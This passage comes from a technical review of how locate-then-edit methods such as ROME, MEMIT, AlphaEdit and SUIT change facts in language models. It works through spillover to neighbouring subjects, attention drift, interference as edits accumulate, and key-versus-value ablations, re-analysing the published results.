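which is a multiple of the single vector w₁ − w₂. With perpendicular directions, adding δ′ reflects h, so its length stays the same and δ′ can't be more than twice as long as h. But nothing in the construction protects the prediction after "Eiffel Tower is a", which the KL term did at least test.

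The two directions are also not guaranteed to play their intended roles. Swapping w₁ and w₂ leaves δ′ unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which one belongs to the new answer. Any difference in their roles has to come from how the search starts or from labels applied afterwards. *SUIT* illustrates the roles with an edit that makes Apple the developer of Chrome. The w₁ part was meant to raise "Apple" and the w₂ part to lower "Google", but each part did both.

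*SUIT* tested whether these directions matter by steering LLaMA-3 with 1,000 CounterFact edits. It computed the ordinary change, δ, without restricting it to two dimensions. It then split δ into the part inside the plane of w₁ and w₂ and the part outside it, and added each part to h separately.

| Part of the ordinary change | Share of squared length | Probability of new answer | Reported logit |
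| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the two directions | 24.17% | 0.67 | −1.44 |
| Outside them | 75.83% | 0.59 | −1.72 |

The inside part has more effect than the outside part, although it is shorter, with 49% of the length of the full δ against 87%. That 49% amounts to about 24% of the squared length, whereas a random plane would hold only about 0.05%, because LLaMA-3 8B's hidden states have 4,096 components. The ordinary search therefore puts a lot of its change where SUIT's search does, although the two searches are independent.

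The other 76% gives the new answer a probability of 0.59 on its own, so we can't assume it is surplus. Most of what makes it effective must lie in directions that SUIT didn't pick. Ordinary changes are better described as redundant, since either part is often enough to produce the new answer. Probability is also a poor scale for comparing the two parts, because it flattens out near 1, and the table doesn't include the full δ. It remains unclear how much of the outside part an edit needs to reach, say, 95%.

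The "logits" are probably average log probabilities, since a raw logit of −1.44 would be oddly low for a word with a probability of 0.67. If so, −1.44 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.24, well below 0.67. That gap would mean that the inside part works very well for some facts and hardly at all for others, and that the typical result is less impressive than the averages suggest.

The test measures only the new answer on the prompt used for the edit, so it provides only indirect evidence about spillover. If the outside part also pushes the Louvre's answer toward "Rome", removing it protects the Louvre in the same way that it weakens the edit, and lengthening the inside part to compensate brings the spillover back. For the same edit strength, removing the outside part would reduce spillover only if that part contributed relatively more to spillover on neighbours than to the edit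 itself. One could check this by adding a fraction of each part to the hidden state at the end of "Louvre" and comparing the answers.

### When the prompt names the edited subject

When a prompt names the edited subject, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is", p is close to 1 at the end of "Tower", so overlap between different subjects can't explain a wrong answer. Wrong answers to these prompts show the effect of adding almost all of d.

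Wang and colleagues used ROME to edit layer 5 of GPT-J. When the prompt asked about another relation of the edited subject, the new answer had an average probability of 48.4% and the true answer 3.3%. The averages were 24.9% and 10.5% when the edited statement came before a question about a different subject.

Wang and colleagues report two sets of MEMIT scores for GPT-J. In one set, the true answer wins on 17.4% and 30.6% of these prompts. That set is identical to their Llama 3 results and is probably a copying error. In the other, the true answer wins on 25.8% and 38.0%, and MEMIT loses one point on ordinary neighbourhood prompts, compared with no loss in the set that matches Llama 3.

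To locate the cause, Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model on prompts that begin with the edited statement and replaced the outputs of six consecutive layers with those from the edited model. As expected, replacing MLP outputs near the edited layer lowered the true answer's probability, by up to 4.59 percentage points. Replacing attention outputs in the middle-to-upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points, out of a total drop of 5.26.

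The edits also shifted the attention weights, which Wang and colleagues call attention drift. The more an edit changed the attention weights of the prompt's last token, the more probable the misplaced new answer was, with correlations of 0.49 when the edited statement came first and 0.62 for other relations.

Patching gives stronger evidence than these correlations. Restoring the unedited model's attention weights cut the new answer's probability by 54.0% when the edited statement came first and by 89.6% for other relations. It raised the true answer's probability by 28.6% and 739.2%, respectively. The last figure may come from a subset of the prompts, since applying it to the full set would take the average well above the unedited model's 8.8%. Restoring only the attention from the prompt's last token to the edited subject's last token worked almost as well as restoring all of it. So even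 when the question is about the Louvre, most of the damage comes through attention to the token "Tower".

Wang and colleagues suggest that the v* objective causes the problem. It rewards any hidden state that leads to the new answer, and one easy way to produce that answer is with a state that draws very strong attention from later heads. Only the KL term limits this, and it uses a single prompt.

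### Whether edits depend on over-attention

Holmov and colleagues go further and argue that edits succeed through over-attention. They trained a single mask to undo 3,000 CounterFact edits by setting some entries of the edited matrix to zero. On GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the entries made the model prefer the original answer again in 82% of unseen ROME edits, compared with 0.2% without the mask. The mask removed the large signal at the edited layer and much of the later attention layers' contribution to the new answer, while the contributions of later MLP layers changed little. When they kept the mask active during editing, success fell from 98% to 38%.

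These results show that different edits rely on many of the same weights. The evidence for a link to attention is weaker. Holmov and colleagues measured how much attention layers contribute to the answer's logit. That contribution rises whenever the subject's token carries more of the new answer, even if the attention weights stay the same, and removing the signal at the edited layer would lower it for the same reason. The drop to 38% may also largely repeat the first result. ROME searches for v* by replacing the output of W, so a mask on W has little effect on that search and mostly blocks the finished update.

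The shared weights may not reflect the value. Each entry of a rank-one update is one component of the written change d multiplied by one component of the trigger. A single mask could therefore undo many edits by deleting rows where most written changes are large, or columns where most triggers are large. In the second case, the shared weights would reflect the component that subjects' keys have in common, which has nothing to do with attention.

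### Whether attention amplifies partial matches

The Louvre's token receives p·d, so later heads might also attend too much to it, even in a prompt that never mentions the Eiffel Tower. An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights with a softmax, which is exponential. Suppose that a head normally puts 10% of its weight on the subject's last token, and that the full d raises that token's score by 4. If the score rises in proportion to p, then:

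| Overlap p | Weight on the subject's token | Written content carried, relative to the full edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 5% |

Over-attention amplifies the edit's effect on a neighbour with p = 0.5, which gets more attention than it did before the edit, but it amplifies the effect on a full match more. For an edit of a given strength, the neighbour gets 26% of the full effect, compared with 50% if attention were fixed. This share can't exceed p as long as the attention weight rises with p, so over-attention may protect neighbours with modest overlap.

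Normalization works in the opposite direction, because attention heads read the hidden state after it has been rescaled. Suppose d is perpendicular to the subject's hidden state and five times as long. Adding all of d makes the component along d 98% of the normalized vector's length. Adding only 0.3 of d still makes it 83%, so a neighbour with p = 0.3 would give the attention heads much the same input as the edited subject. If d is only as long as the hidden state, the figures are 71% and 29%. A longer d can therefore both increase the damage to neighbours and make weak overlaps have almost as much effect as strong ones.

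The limited evidence suggests that attention drift isn't the main problem for similar subjects. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on attention drift to the search for v*. With ROME on GPT-J, the penalty recovered about 60% of the loss when the edited statement came before the question. On ordinary neighbourhood prompts, it raised the score only from 80.3 to 80.9, against 82.4 for the unedited model. Even that gain is uncertain, because a separate table gives the score without the penalty as 79.5. The penalty compares attention only on prompts about the edited subject, so it might miss drift towards the Louvre's token. Restoring the original attention weights on ordinary neighbourhood prompts would test this more directly, but Wang and colleagues restored them only on prompts that mention the edited subject.

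## What changes when MEMIT writes many facts

A ROME edit gives the Louvre a fraction of one written change. MEMIT can write thousands of facts at once, and the Louvre then receives a small fraction of every written change in the batch. The total depends on how those changes relate to one another, which doesn't matter for a single edit.

### The batch formula

Let the columns of K be the keys of the n edited subjects (not the old keys, as in ROME's derivation), and let the columns of D be their written changes d₁ to dₙ. MEMIT's update is

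Ŵ = W + DKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here, C is an average over ordinary tokens, and λ is its weight. Unlike in ROME, the scale of C matters because C is weighed against KKᵀ, so λ determines how much MEMIT compromises the new facts to preserve the old outputs. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the default λ as 15,000. In effect, MEMIT weighs the batch against 15,000 ordinary keys, so 1,000 edits have one-fifteenth of C's weight and 10,000 have two-thirds. As λ approaches zero, every edited key gets exactly its new value, as in ROME.

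For a single edit, with q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, the edited subject receives q/(λ + q) of d instead of all of it. An average key in Llama-3 8B has a q of 14,336, which is the number of components in a key, so the fraction is about 0.49. Names probably have a larger q, so they receive a larger fraction. The Louvre's fraction shrinks by the same factor, from p to p · q/(λ + q). Raising λ for a single edit therefore has the same effect as shortening d and doesn't make the trigger more selective.

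### Spreading one change over several layers

MEMIT makes up part of this shortfall by editing several layers. For each fact, it first finds a target for the subject's hidden state at the last edited layer. It then edits the layers from lowest to highest, measuring the remaining gap between the hidden state and the target before each edit and assigning the layer a share of it. With layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, layer 3 gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 everything that is left. If each edit achieved half of its assigned share, and the changes passed upwards unaltered, the six edits would still close 77% of the original gap.

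Spreading the edit across six layers also changes how much of it reaches a neighbouring subject. If the layers contribute equally, the Louvre receives a fraction of the full change roughly equal to the average of its six overlap coefficients. An overlap of 1 in one layer and 0 in the others would pass on only a sixth of the change. Spreading therefore reduces spillover from a chance overlap in one layer, but not between subjects whose keys are similar in all six.

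The averaging is only approximate, because an edit in one layer alters the keys in the next. When the edit to layer 3 changes the Louvre's hidden state, layer 4 computes the Louvre's key from the changed state, through a normalization and a nonlinear function. MEMIT recomputes the edited subjects' keys as it moves up the layers, but not their neighbours' keys. The exact result for ROME, that an edit leaves a neighbour's key unchanged, therefore holds for MEMIT only in the lowest edited layer.

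Giving each layer its own independent objective, instead of using MEMIT's usual spreading, seems to have little effect on the scores. Liu and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into Qwen3-8B in one batch. With the usual spreading, the top answer was the new one for 92.1% of the edits and the original one for 8.5% of the unrelated prompts. With independent objectives, the figures were 91.3% and 8.8%.

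Dependence between layers causes more trouble when edits are made one at a time, because each new edit to a low layer changes the keys under which higher layers stored earlier facts. A sequential version of the method that computed target values on the original model reached 89.7% success, 2.4 points below the batch version. Computing each target on the model as edited so far raised success to 93.8%. The score for unrelated prompts stayed between 8.3% and 9.0% throughout.

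### From one contribution to a sum

In an edited layer, a neighbour with key k now receives

Ŵk = Wk + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

where the coefficients c are the entries of Kᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹k. If the edited keys are perpendicular to one another after whitening, each coefficient is the neighbour's p for that edit, reduced by the factor q/(λ + q). If they overlap, the inverse adjusts all the coefficients together.

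Hu and colleagues derive the corresponding sum for ROME edits made one after another:

Wₙk = W₀k + p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Here each dᵢ is the difference between the target value for edit i and the matrix's output just before that edit. The same sum describes the change to facts already written, except that each edit receives contributions only from later edits. In a run of 1,000 edits, the first receives contributions from the other 999 and the last receives none.

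Hu and colleagues reason that d is never zero, so only a p of zero can prevent interference, and that otherwise interference grows linearly towards infinity. They also made repeated ROME edits to GPT-J and found that its confidence in unrelated facts gradually declined until it lost them. The decline is real, but the mixed-key fault in ROME's original code can cause a similar one. Interference also needn't grow linearly, because it is a sum of vectors, and vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel.

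### How small overlaps add up

Suppose the Louvre has an overlap of 0.01 with each of 1,000 edited subjects, and all the written changes are equally long. If the changes all point the same way, their total effect on the Louvre is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 times the length of one written change. If their directions are independent, the total is typically √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.3 times that length.

Between these extremes, if the average cosine between pairs of written changes is r, the total is p√(n + n(n − 1)r) times the length of one change. The table shows this total for p = 0.01.

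| Edits | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | Fully aligned (r = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

A cosine of only 0.01 per pair more than triples the total after 1,000 edits. Once n is well above 1/r, the total grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

The signs of the overlaps matter too. If each were randomly 0.01 or −0.01, even fully aligned changes would add up to only about 0.3. The overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured cluster around zero, but a component shared by many subjects' keys would push them towards positive values. Linear growth requires the overlaps to have mostly the same sign and the written changes to have a common direction.

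Edits that introduce the same answer probably push the hidden state in a common direction, so their effects add up. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 edits move something to Rome, and that each full change favours "Rome" over "Paris" by 10 logits. At an overlap of 0.01, one such edit shifts the Louvre's answer by 0.1 logits, but all 50 shift it by 5, enough to overturn a 3-logit lead for "Paris". The other 950 edits mostly promote other words. They could disturb the Louvre's hidden state considerably without making "Rome" overtake "Paris", and the neighbourhood score would not reflect that.

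### Measuring superimposed noise

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, measured this accumulation, which they call superimposed noise. They write each update as αβᵀ, where α is the written change and β the trigger, so kᵀβ is the fraction of α that a key receives. For an edited subject with key kₑ, the noise is the squared length of everything that all the edits add at that key, minus the squared length of what the subject's own edit adds. Expanding it gives a sum of terms of the form

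(kₑᵀβᵢ) × (αᵢᵀαⱼ) × (kₑᵀβⱼ)

over all pairs of edits except the subject's own edit paired with itself. The outer factors depend on the keys and the middle one on the written changes. For an unedited neighbour, the same sum over all pairs gives the squared length of the total spillover.

The noise is a flawed measure of damage to an edit because it compares only lengths. If an edit adds (1, 0) at its own key and the other edits add (−1, 1), the result is (0, 1). The noise is zero because (0, 1) has the same length as (1, 0), even though the result is perpendicular to the intended one.

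Cao and colleagues tracked the noise on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3 8B during sequences of CounterFact edits. Edit success fell as noise rose, slowly at first, then sharply past a threshold. They left MEMIT off the Llama-3 plot because its noise was too large to show alongside AlphaEdit's. On GPT-2 XL, the average kᵀβ between different edits was much smaller with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, which they attribute to AlphaEdit's better triggers. However, this average keeps the signs, so positive and negative overlaps can cancel out. The smaller overlaps only delayed the problem, since AlphaEdit also deteriorated as edits accumulated.

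Noise rises with the number of edits, so the link between noise and success is hard to interpret. DeltaEdit provides a better test. It computes triggers as AlphaEdit does, but when earlier edits already add too much at a new subject's key, it keeps the new written change perpendicular to the main directions of the earlier ones. The table gives results after 3,000 sequential CounterFact edits. The last two columns cover other subjects with the same relation. Cao and colleagues define the original answer as the model's output before editing.

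| Model | Editor | New answer on top | Neighbour's original answer on top | Neighbour's original answer ahead of the new one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.5 | 0.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 25.7 | 12.7 | 69.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 85.9 | 53.2 | 92.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | DeltaEdit | 93.8 | 53.3 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | AlphaEdit | 77.1 | 17.6 | 64.4 |
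| Llama-3 8B | DeltaEdit | 93.9 | 34.2 | 78.7 |

On Llama-3, constraining only the written changes nearly doubled the share of neighbours that kept their original answer. (The paper's text claims a gain of 43.52% in edit success on this model, but its table shows 16.8 points.) This is good evidence that written changes affect how spillover accumulates. However, the projection could change both their directions and their lengths, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two.

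On GPT-2 XL, scores for neighbours barely improved. Cao and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on this model to AlphaEdit's already strong performance, but 53% leaves plenty of room for improvement. Another possible reason is that GPT-2 XL has too few directions to keep all the edits separate. DeltaEdit rules out at most three-quarters of the available directions, which is 1,200 in GPT-2 XL and 3,072 in Llama-3 8B. After 1,200 edits, new changes in GPT-2 XL can no longer avoid all the old ones, whereas Llama-3 has enough directions for all 3,000 edits.

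DeltaEdit also had no clear advantage on the zsRE benchmark. Cao and colleagues suggest that zsRE's answers are less alike than CounterFact's, so the written changes interfere less to begin with. This explanation fits the example of the 50 edits to Rome, but they didn't report the cosines that would confirm it.

The table also shows a limit of the neighbourhood score, which its last column resembles. After 3,000 ROME edits, GPT-2 XL hardly ever gave a neighbour's original answer, yet it still ranked that answer above the new one 84.6% of the time. Once other words have displaced both answers, comparing them reveals little about the damage.

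### Why a batch survives when a sequence fails

Whether a model fails this way depends on more than the subjects' keys. On Llama-3 8B, Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed within 2,000 edits when they made them one at a time, whereas batch editing still worked after 10,000. The dataset and starting model were the same, so the original overlaps between keys were too. This counts against Hu and colleagues' conclusion that overlap is the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail. Overlap may be necessary for the failure, but whether it happens depends on how the editor combines its updates.

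Liu and colleagues derive upper limits on how large the edited matrix can become:

- If the editor ignores earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to their number.
- If it adds the earlier subjects' keys to the matrix it inverts, the limit rises with the logarithm of that number.
- If every step reproduces the batch solution for all the facts so far, the limit is constant.

An example with a single component, in which every edit has the same key and the same written change, shows that the matrix can reach these limits. This is the fully aligned case again, so the linear limit describes a worst case, though an artificial one. In practice, writing the same fact repeatedly would produce smaller and smaller changes, because the matrix would already return most of the desired value.

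The limits also assume that keys and written changes never exceed a fixed length. Liu and colleagues note that both can grow with the weights, and they use this to explain the explosive growth just before a model collapses. Damage to the matrix can therefore lengthen the next written change, which causes more damage.

Their own method computes every key and target on the original model and matches the batch solution after each edit. After a version based on AlphaEdit made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B, the model ranked the original answer first for 20.8% of unrelated prompts. SERAC, which leaves the model's weights alone and whose edits all failed in this test, scored 21.6%, so the unedited model's score is presumably close to that. If so, the edits lowered the score by less than a point, which is impressive, but nearly four-fifths of the prompts failed before any editing, and the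 score can't show further damage on those.

### Several edits to one subject

Edits overlap most when they concern the same subject. An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location and another to its architect have almost the same key, so the trigger doesn't distinguish them, and the result depends on the values.

If n edits in a batch share a key, W returns approximately the average of their written changes, so each of ten edits gets about a tenth of its own change. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested this in *MEMIT-Merge* by giving a set of invented facts either different subjects or the single subject "John Smith". Batch size had almost no effect on success when the subjects differed, but with one subject, success fell sharply at a batch size of two and below 50% at ten.

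The proposed remedy, MEMIT-Merge, uses one joint value per subject. The table shows the results for batches of 100 edits. Specificity here measures whether answers about unrelated facts stay unchanged.

| Model | Method | Success, one subject | Success, different subjects | Specificity, one subject | Specificity, different subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
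| GPT-J | MEMIT-Merge | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3 8B | MEMIT | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3 8B | MEMIT-Merge | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Merging helps a lot, but at this batch size the success rate is still well below the 90% reported in the paper's abstract. A single vector may not be able to encode 100 facts about John Smith.

MEMIT has unusually high specificity when all its edits are to one subject. Under MEMIT's formula, this happens because even a hundred such edits share one trigger, so an unrelated fact receives a single fraction of a single averaged change. When the edits are to different subjects, each has its own trigger, and their contributions add up. Dong and colleagues instead attribute the high specificity to the failure of most of the edits. That explanation fits less well, because MEMIT-Merge succeeds about twice as often and has the same specificity.

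Edits can conflict even when their keys are close but not identical. Dong and colleagues also built batches from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct keys that were on average 0, 10 or 25 apart. The closer the keys were, the less often the edits succeeded.

When two edits to the same subject are made in sequence, the later one tends to damage the earlier one. If ROME stores v₁ under the Eiffel Tower's key and then stores v₂ under the same key, the matrix returns v₂ exactly, and the first fact is kept only if v₂ also encodes it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* reports paired MEMIT edits on GPT-J in which the first edit succeeded much less often when the second concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one.

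The same study then varied the number of facts it changed per subject from one to three, while keeping the total number of edits constant. With more facts changed per subject, the edits succeeded less often on both the original and reworded prompts, but the neighbourhood score didn't change.

The sums predict a flat score if the written changes are roughly independent. Three edits to the Eiffel Tower give the Louvre a total change of p(d₁ + d₂ + d₃), and three edits to different towers give it p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃. If the overlaps are similar in size, both totals are typically √3 times as long as one contribution. If the changes to one subject were strongly aligned, spillover should have increased with the number of facts per subject. But the score is a weak test of alignment, since each neighbourhood prompt compares two answers relevant to only one of the three edits.

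The result shows that edits can interfere badly with one another while the neighbourhood score stays the same. Success on earlier edits, which Cao and colleagues also used to judge the harm from noise, is therefore a poor substitute for testing unedited subjects.

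## Experiments that change only the key or only the value

*SUIT* tests the two parts most directly, with an ablation that gives AlphaEdit a new key, a new value, or both. The new key leaves out the component that subjects' keys share, and the new value confines the written change to two learned directions. All four versions, including the original, use AlphaEdit's update formula, and each made 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 8B in batches of 100. Specificity in this test is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the model still generates the correct answer. The unedited model scores 100 because the test uses only facts it got right before editing.

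| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| New key only | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| New value only | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| Both (SUIT) | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

AlphaEdit loses the correct answer on 69% of the prompts. The new key alone prevents 63% of those losses and the new value alone prevents 20%, so the key matters much more in this test.

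How much credit each part gets depends on which one comes first. The new key adds 43.7 points to AlphaEdit, but only 29.6 to the version that already has the new value. The new value adds 13.6 points to AlphaEdit and takes away 0.5 once the new key is in place. Averaging the two orders gives about 36.7 points for the key and 6.6 for the value. (These averages are arithmetic on the table, not a result that SUIT reports.)

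The formula predicts an order effect like this. A neighbour receives p·d, so if the new key brings p close to zero, improving d makes little further difference. The split also depends on which score is used. SUIT's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three columns, and the same averaging on that score attributes about 22 points to the key and about 9 to the value.

The loss of 0.5 is too small to be meaningful. Specificity rose from 74.2 to 77.2 when SUIT estimated the shared component from 25,799 subjects instead of 10,000. On GPT-J, *SUIT* reports a specificity of 67.7 in one table and 64.1 in another, for what seems to be the same experiment. Differences of about 3 points may therefore be noise, but the key's effect is far larger.

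### The new key weakens the edit

The new key alone lowers generalization by 10.8 points. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the shared part of the Eiffel Tower's key has a squared length of 4, the specific part has a squared length of 6, and the Louvre's key matches only the shared part. With the identity matrix in place of C, the Louvre's p is 4/10, or 0.4. If rewording the question about the tower keeps the shared part's contribution at 4 but cuts the specific part's from 6 to 4.5, the reworded prompt's p is 8.5/10, or 0.85.

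If the editor removes the shared part from k*, the Louvre's p falls to 0. But the reworded prompt's p also falls, to 4.5/6 = 0.75, because the part that rewording left unchanged no longer counts.

*SUIT* supports this explanation. It compares keys in 1,000 sets, each with two subjects in two contexts, and measures the squared distance that each part of the key moves.

| Part of the key | Moved by changing the context | Moved by changing the subject |
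| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed (shared) | 0.42 | 4.52 |
| Retained (specific) | 2.79 | 18.09 |

On LLaMA-3, the removed part holds at least 40% of the keys' energy but accounts for only 13% of the movement between contexts. SUIT emphasizes that changing the subject moves the retained part further than the removed part, and this holds even after adjusting for length. However, the removed part moves about 11 times as much between subjects as between contexts, compared with 6.5 times for the retained part. So the removed "shared" part also carries some information about the subject, and does so consistently across contexts.

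Adding the new value to the new key restores 12.4 points of generalization and leaves specificity about the same. The value therefore does more than one would infer from the 6.6 points alone. To reach the same generalization, the key-only version would need to use a longer d or remove less of the shared part, and either change would probably lower specificity somewhat. SUIT also tuned the amount removed on the full method, so the key-only version may not be at its best setting.

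### What the strict score counts

*SUIT* also gives results on the usual neighbourhood score. On LLaMA-3, AlphaEdit scores 72.7 and SUIT scores 84.4. The gap is 11.7 points, against 43.2 on the strict score. If both scores cover the same prompts, subtraction gives this breakdown:

| Method | Original answer on top | New answer ahead of the original | Original ahead of the new answer, but another word on top |
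| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 31.0% | 27.3% | 41.7% |
| SUIT | 74.2% | 15.6% | 10.2% |

Almost three-quarters of SUIT's gain comes from the last column, which covers cases where the Louvre's location changes from Paris to something other than Rome. One of the other 999 edits may have written the wrong answer, or the edits may have damaged the hidden state more generally. The ablation gives only the strict score for the versions that change just the key or just the value, so we can't tell which change prevents which kind of error.

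The gain also extends to unrelated subjects. On zsRE, where the test questions are about unrelated facts, SUIT raised the share of answers with an unchanged first token from 31.2% to 51.9% on LLaMA-3 and from 30.1% to 64.4% on Qwen2.5. This fits the proposed mechanism, because removing a component that all subjects share should protect unrelated subjects too. But the ablation therefore measures general protection as well as protection of similar subjects such as the Louvre.

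The number of edits matters a great deal. After 5,000 edits to LLaMA-3, strict specificity was 19.5 for SUIT and 12.8 for AlphaEdit. SUIT's neighbourhood score had hardly moved, from 84.4 to 83.2, because the new answers still rarely became more likely than the original ones, but other words had become more likely than both. After 500 edits to LLaMA-2 13B, strict specificity was 81.7 for SUIT and 68.4 for AlphaEdit, a gap of 13.3 points. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but the gap for a single edit is probably smaller.

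Repeated editing also makes it harder to separate the effects of the two parts. Editors of this kind normally compute each batch's target values on the model as edited so far. After the first batch, the key-only version and AlphaEdit are therefore working on different models, so the changes they write also differ. AlphaEdit is more sensitive to this history than SUIT. Applying the same 1,000 edits one at a time lowered AlphaEdit's specificity from 31.0 to 16.5, but SUIT's only from 74.2 to 71.9.

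### Removing more or less of the shared component

The ablation covers only LLaMA-3. For GPT-J and Qwen2.5, *SUIT* varies the energy threshold, which is the fraction of the keys' energy that the method removes, and keeps the new value in place throughout.

| Energy removed | GPT-J generalization | GPT-J specificity | Qwen2.5 generalization | Qwen2.5 specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit (no removal, ordinary value) | 95.0 | 49.0 | 91.6 | 43.4 |
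| 0.1 | 94.7 | 63.7 | 91.1 | 71.1 |
| 0.3 | 94.8 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 70.4 |
| 0.6 | 94.6 | 67.7 | 91.6 | 72.3 |
| 0.9 | 93.1 | 68.5 | 91.0 | 72.6 |

Most of the improvement appears at the lowest threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 adds about 5 points on GPT-J and 1.5 on Qwen2.5, where the scores rise and fall in between.

One explanation is that a few leading directions cause most of the harm. SUIT always removes at least the first direction, which might hold much more than a tenth of the energy. The other explanation is that the new value accounts for most of the effect on these models. The sweep can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no version with the new value and an unchanged key. I wouldn't assume that LLaMA-3's split between key and value applies to GPT-J or Qwen2.5.

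The other sweep, on LLaMA-3, varied the penalty that keeps the value's two directions distinct. Changing this penalty had a smaller effect than changing the energy threshold. The penalty controls the angle between the two directions but doesn't directly control the length of d, so this result doesn't show that the written change is unimportant.

### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit, the baseline in these tests, is itself a change to the trigger. It starts from a matrix K₀ of keys for knowledge that the edit should preserve. A singular value decomposition of K₀K₀ᵀ finds the directions in which those keys are nearly zero. With these directions as the columns of U₀, the projection matrix is P = U₀U₀ᵀ, and the update is

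Δ = DKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + λI)⁻¹

K holds the keys of the current edits, D their written changes, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. For a single first edit, the fraction of d that another key k receives simplifies to

k*ᵀPk / (λ + k*ᵀPk*)

Apart from λ, this is the overlap coefficient with P in place of C⁻¹. In ROME, C⁻¹ gradually reduces the weight of a direction as ordinary keys grow larger in it. P instead gives a direction full weight if the size of ordinary keys in it is below a cut-off, and no weight if it is above.

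If the preserved keys had no component in the kept directions, Pk would be zero for each of them and the edit couldn't affect them. This is the basis of AlphaEdit's theoretical guarantee. But if K₀ contained the Eiffel Tower's key, Pk* would also be zero and the edit would be impossible. The edit can succeed only if the tower's key has a component in the kept directions, and the Louvre's key may have one there too. The guarantee is also approximate in practice, since the usual cut-off of 0.02 keeps directions in which the preserved keys have small but nonzero components.

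Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original CounterFact experiments with the official code. Each run made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. These are the specificity scores:

| Model | Unedited | AlphaEdit, original | AlphaEdit, reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 89.5 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 83.4 | 75.5 | 75.7 |

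Suresh and Hariharan define specificity as the share of predictions that stay unchanged. An unedited model would score 100 by that definition, so the reported numbers are presumably ordinary neighbourhood scores. The reproduction agrees closely with the original results, and in both the scores fall after editing, from about 8 points on GPT-J to more than 20 on Llama-3. On Llama-3.2 1B, which the original experiments didn't include, the score fell from 85.1 to 60.0. In longer runs, performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000.

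*SUIT* includes MEMIT as a comparison, which lets us see what the projection adds. The test again uses 1,000 edits in batches of 100 and the strict score.

| Model | MEMIT generalization | AlphaEdit generalization | MEMIT specificity | AlphaEdit specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 74.0 | 88.7 | 28.2 | 31.0 |
| GPT-J | 90.4 | 95.0 | 35.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0 | 91.6 | 9.2 | 43.4 |

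Specificity improves on every model, and the edits also generalize better, so AlphaEdit isn't protecting neighbours simply by editing less. Not all of the improvement comes from the projection, because AlphaEdit's formula also includes the keys of earlier edits, Kₚ, which MEMIT's doesn't.

ROME and MEMIT both use C to preserve other knowledge, so the table compares two ways of weighting directions rather than protection with no protection. Suresh and Hariharan incorrectly say that neither method has a term for this, and they leave C out of both formulas.

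### An adapter that changes the incoming keys

The adapter that Yan and colleagues trained works in the opposite direction. Instead of lowering the overlap with other subjects, it raises the overlap with other names for the edited subject. The adapter sits just before the edited matrix and changes an incoming key k to

k + gate(k) · proj(k)

Training pulls the subject's other keys towards k*, while a second term keeps k* in place. A gate controls whether the change applies to each token. The new fact's k* and d should therefore stay almost the same, which makes this a fairly clean test of the trigger on single edits.

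The table shows locality and success on alternative names that were not in the adapter's training data. EMMET is related to MEMIT but keeps ROME's exact constraint.

| Model | Editor | Locality, without adapter | Locality, with adapter | Other names, without adapter | Other names, with adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 96.1 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 75.5 |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 94.1 | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.8 |
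| Qwen2 7B | ROME | 95.6 | 91.0 | 62.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | MEMIT | 90.3 | 81.8 | 74.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | EMMET | 92.5 | 76.4 | 70.5 | 89.2 |

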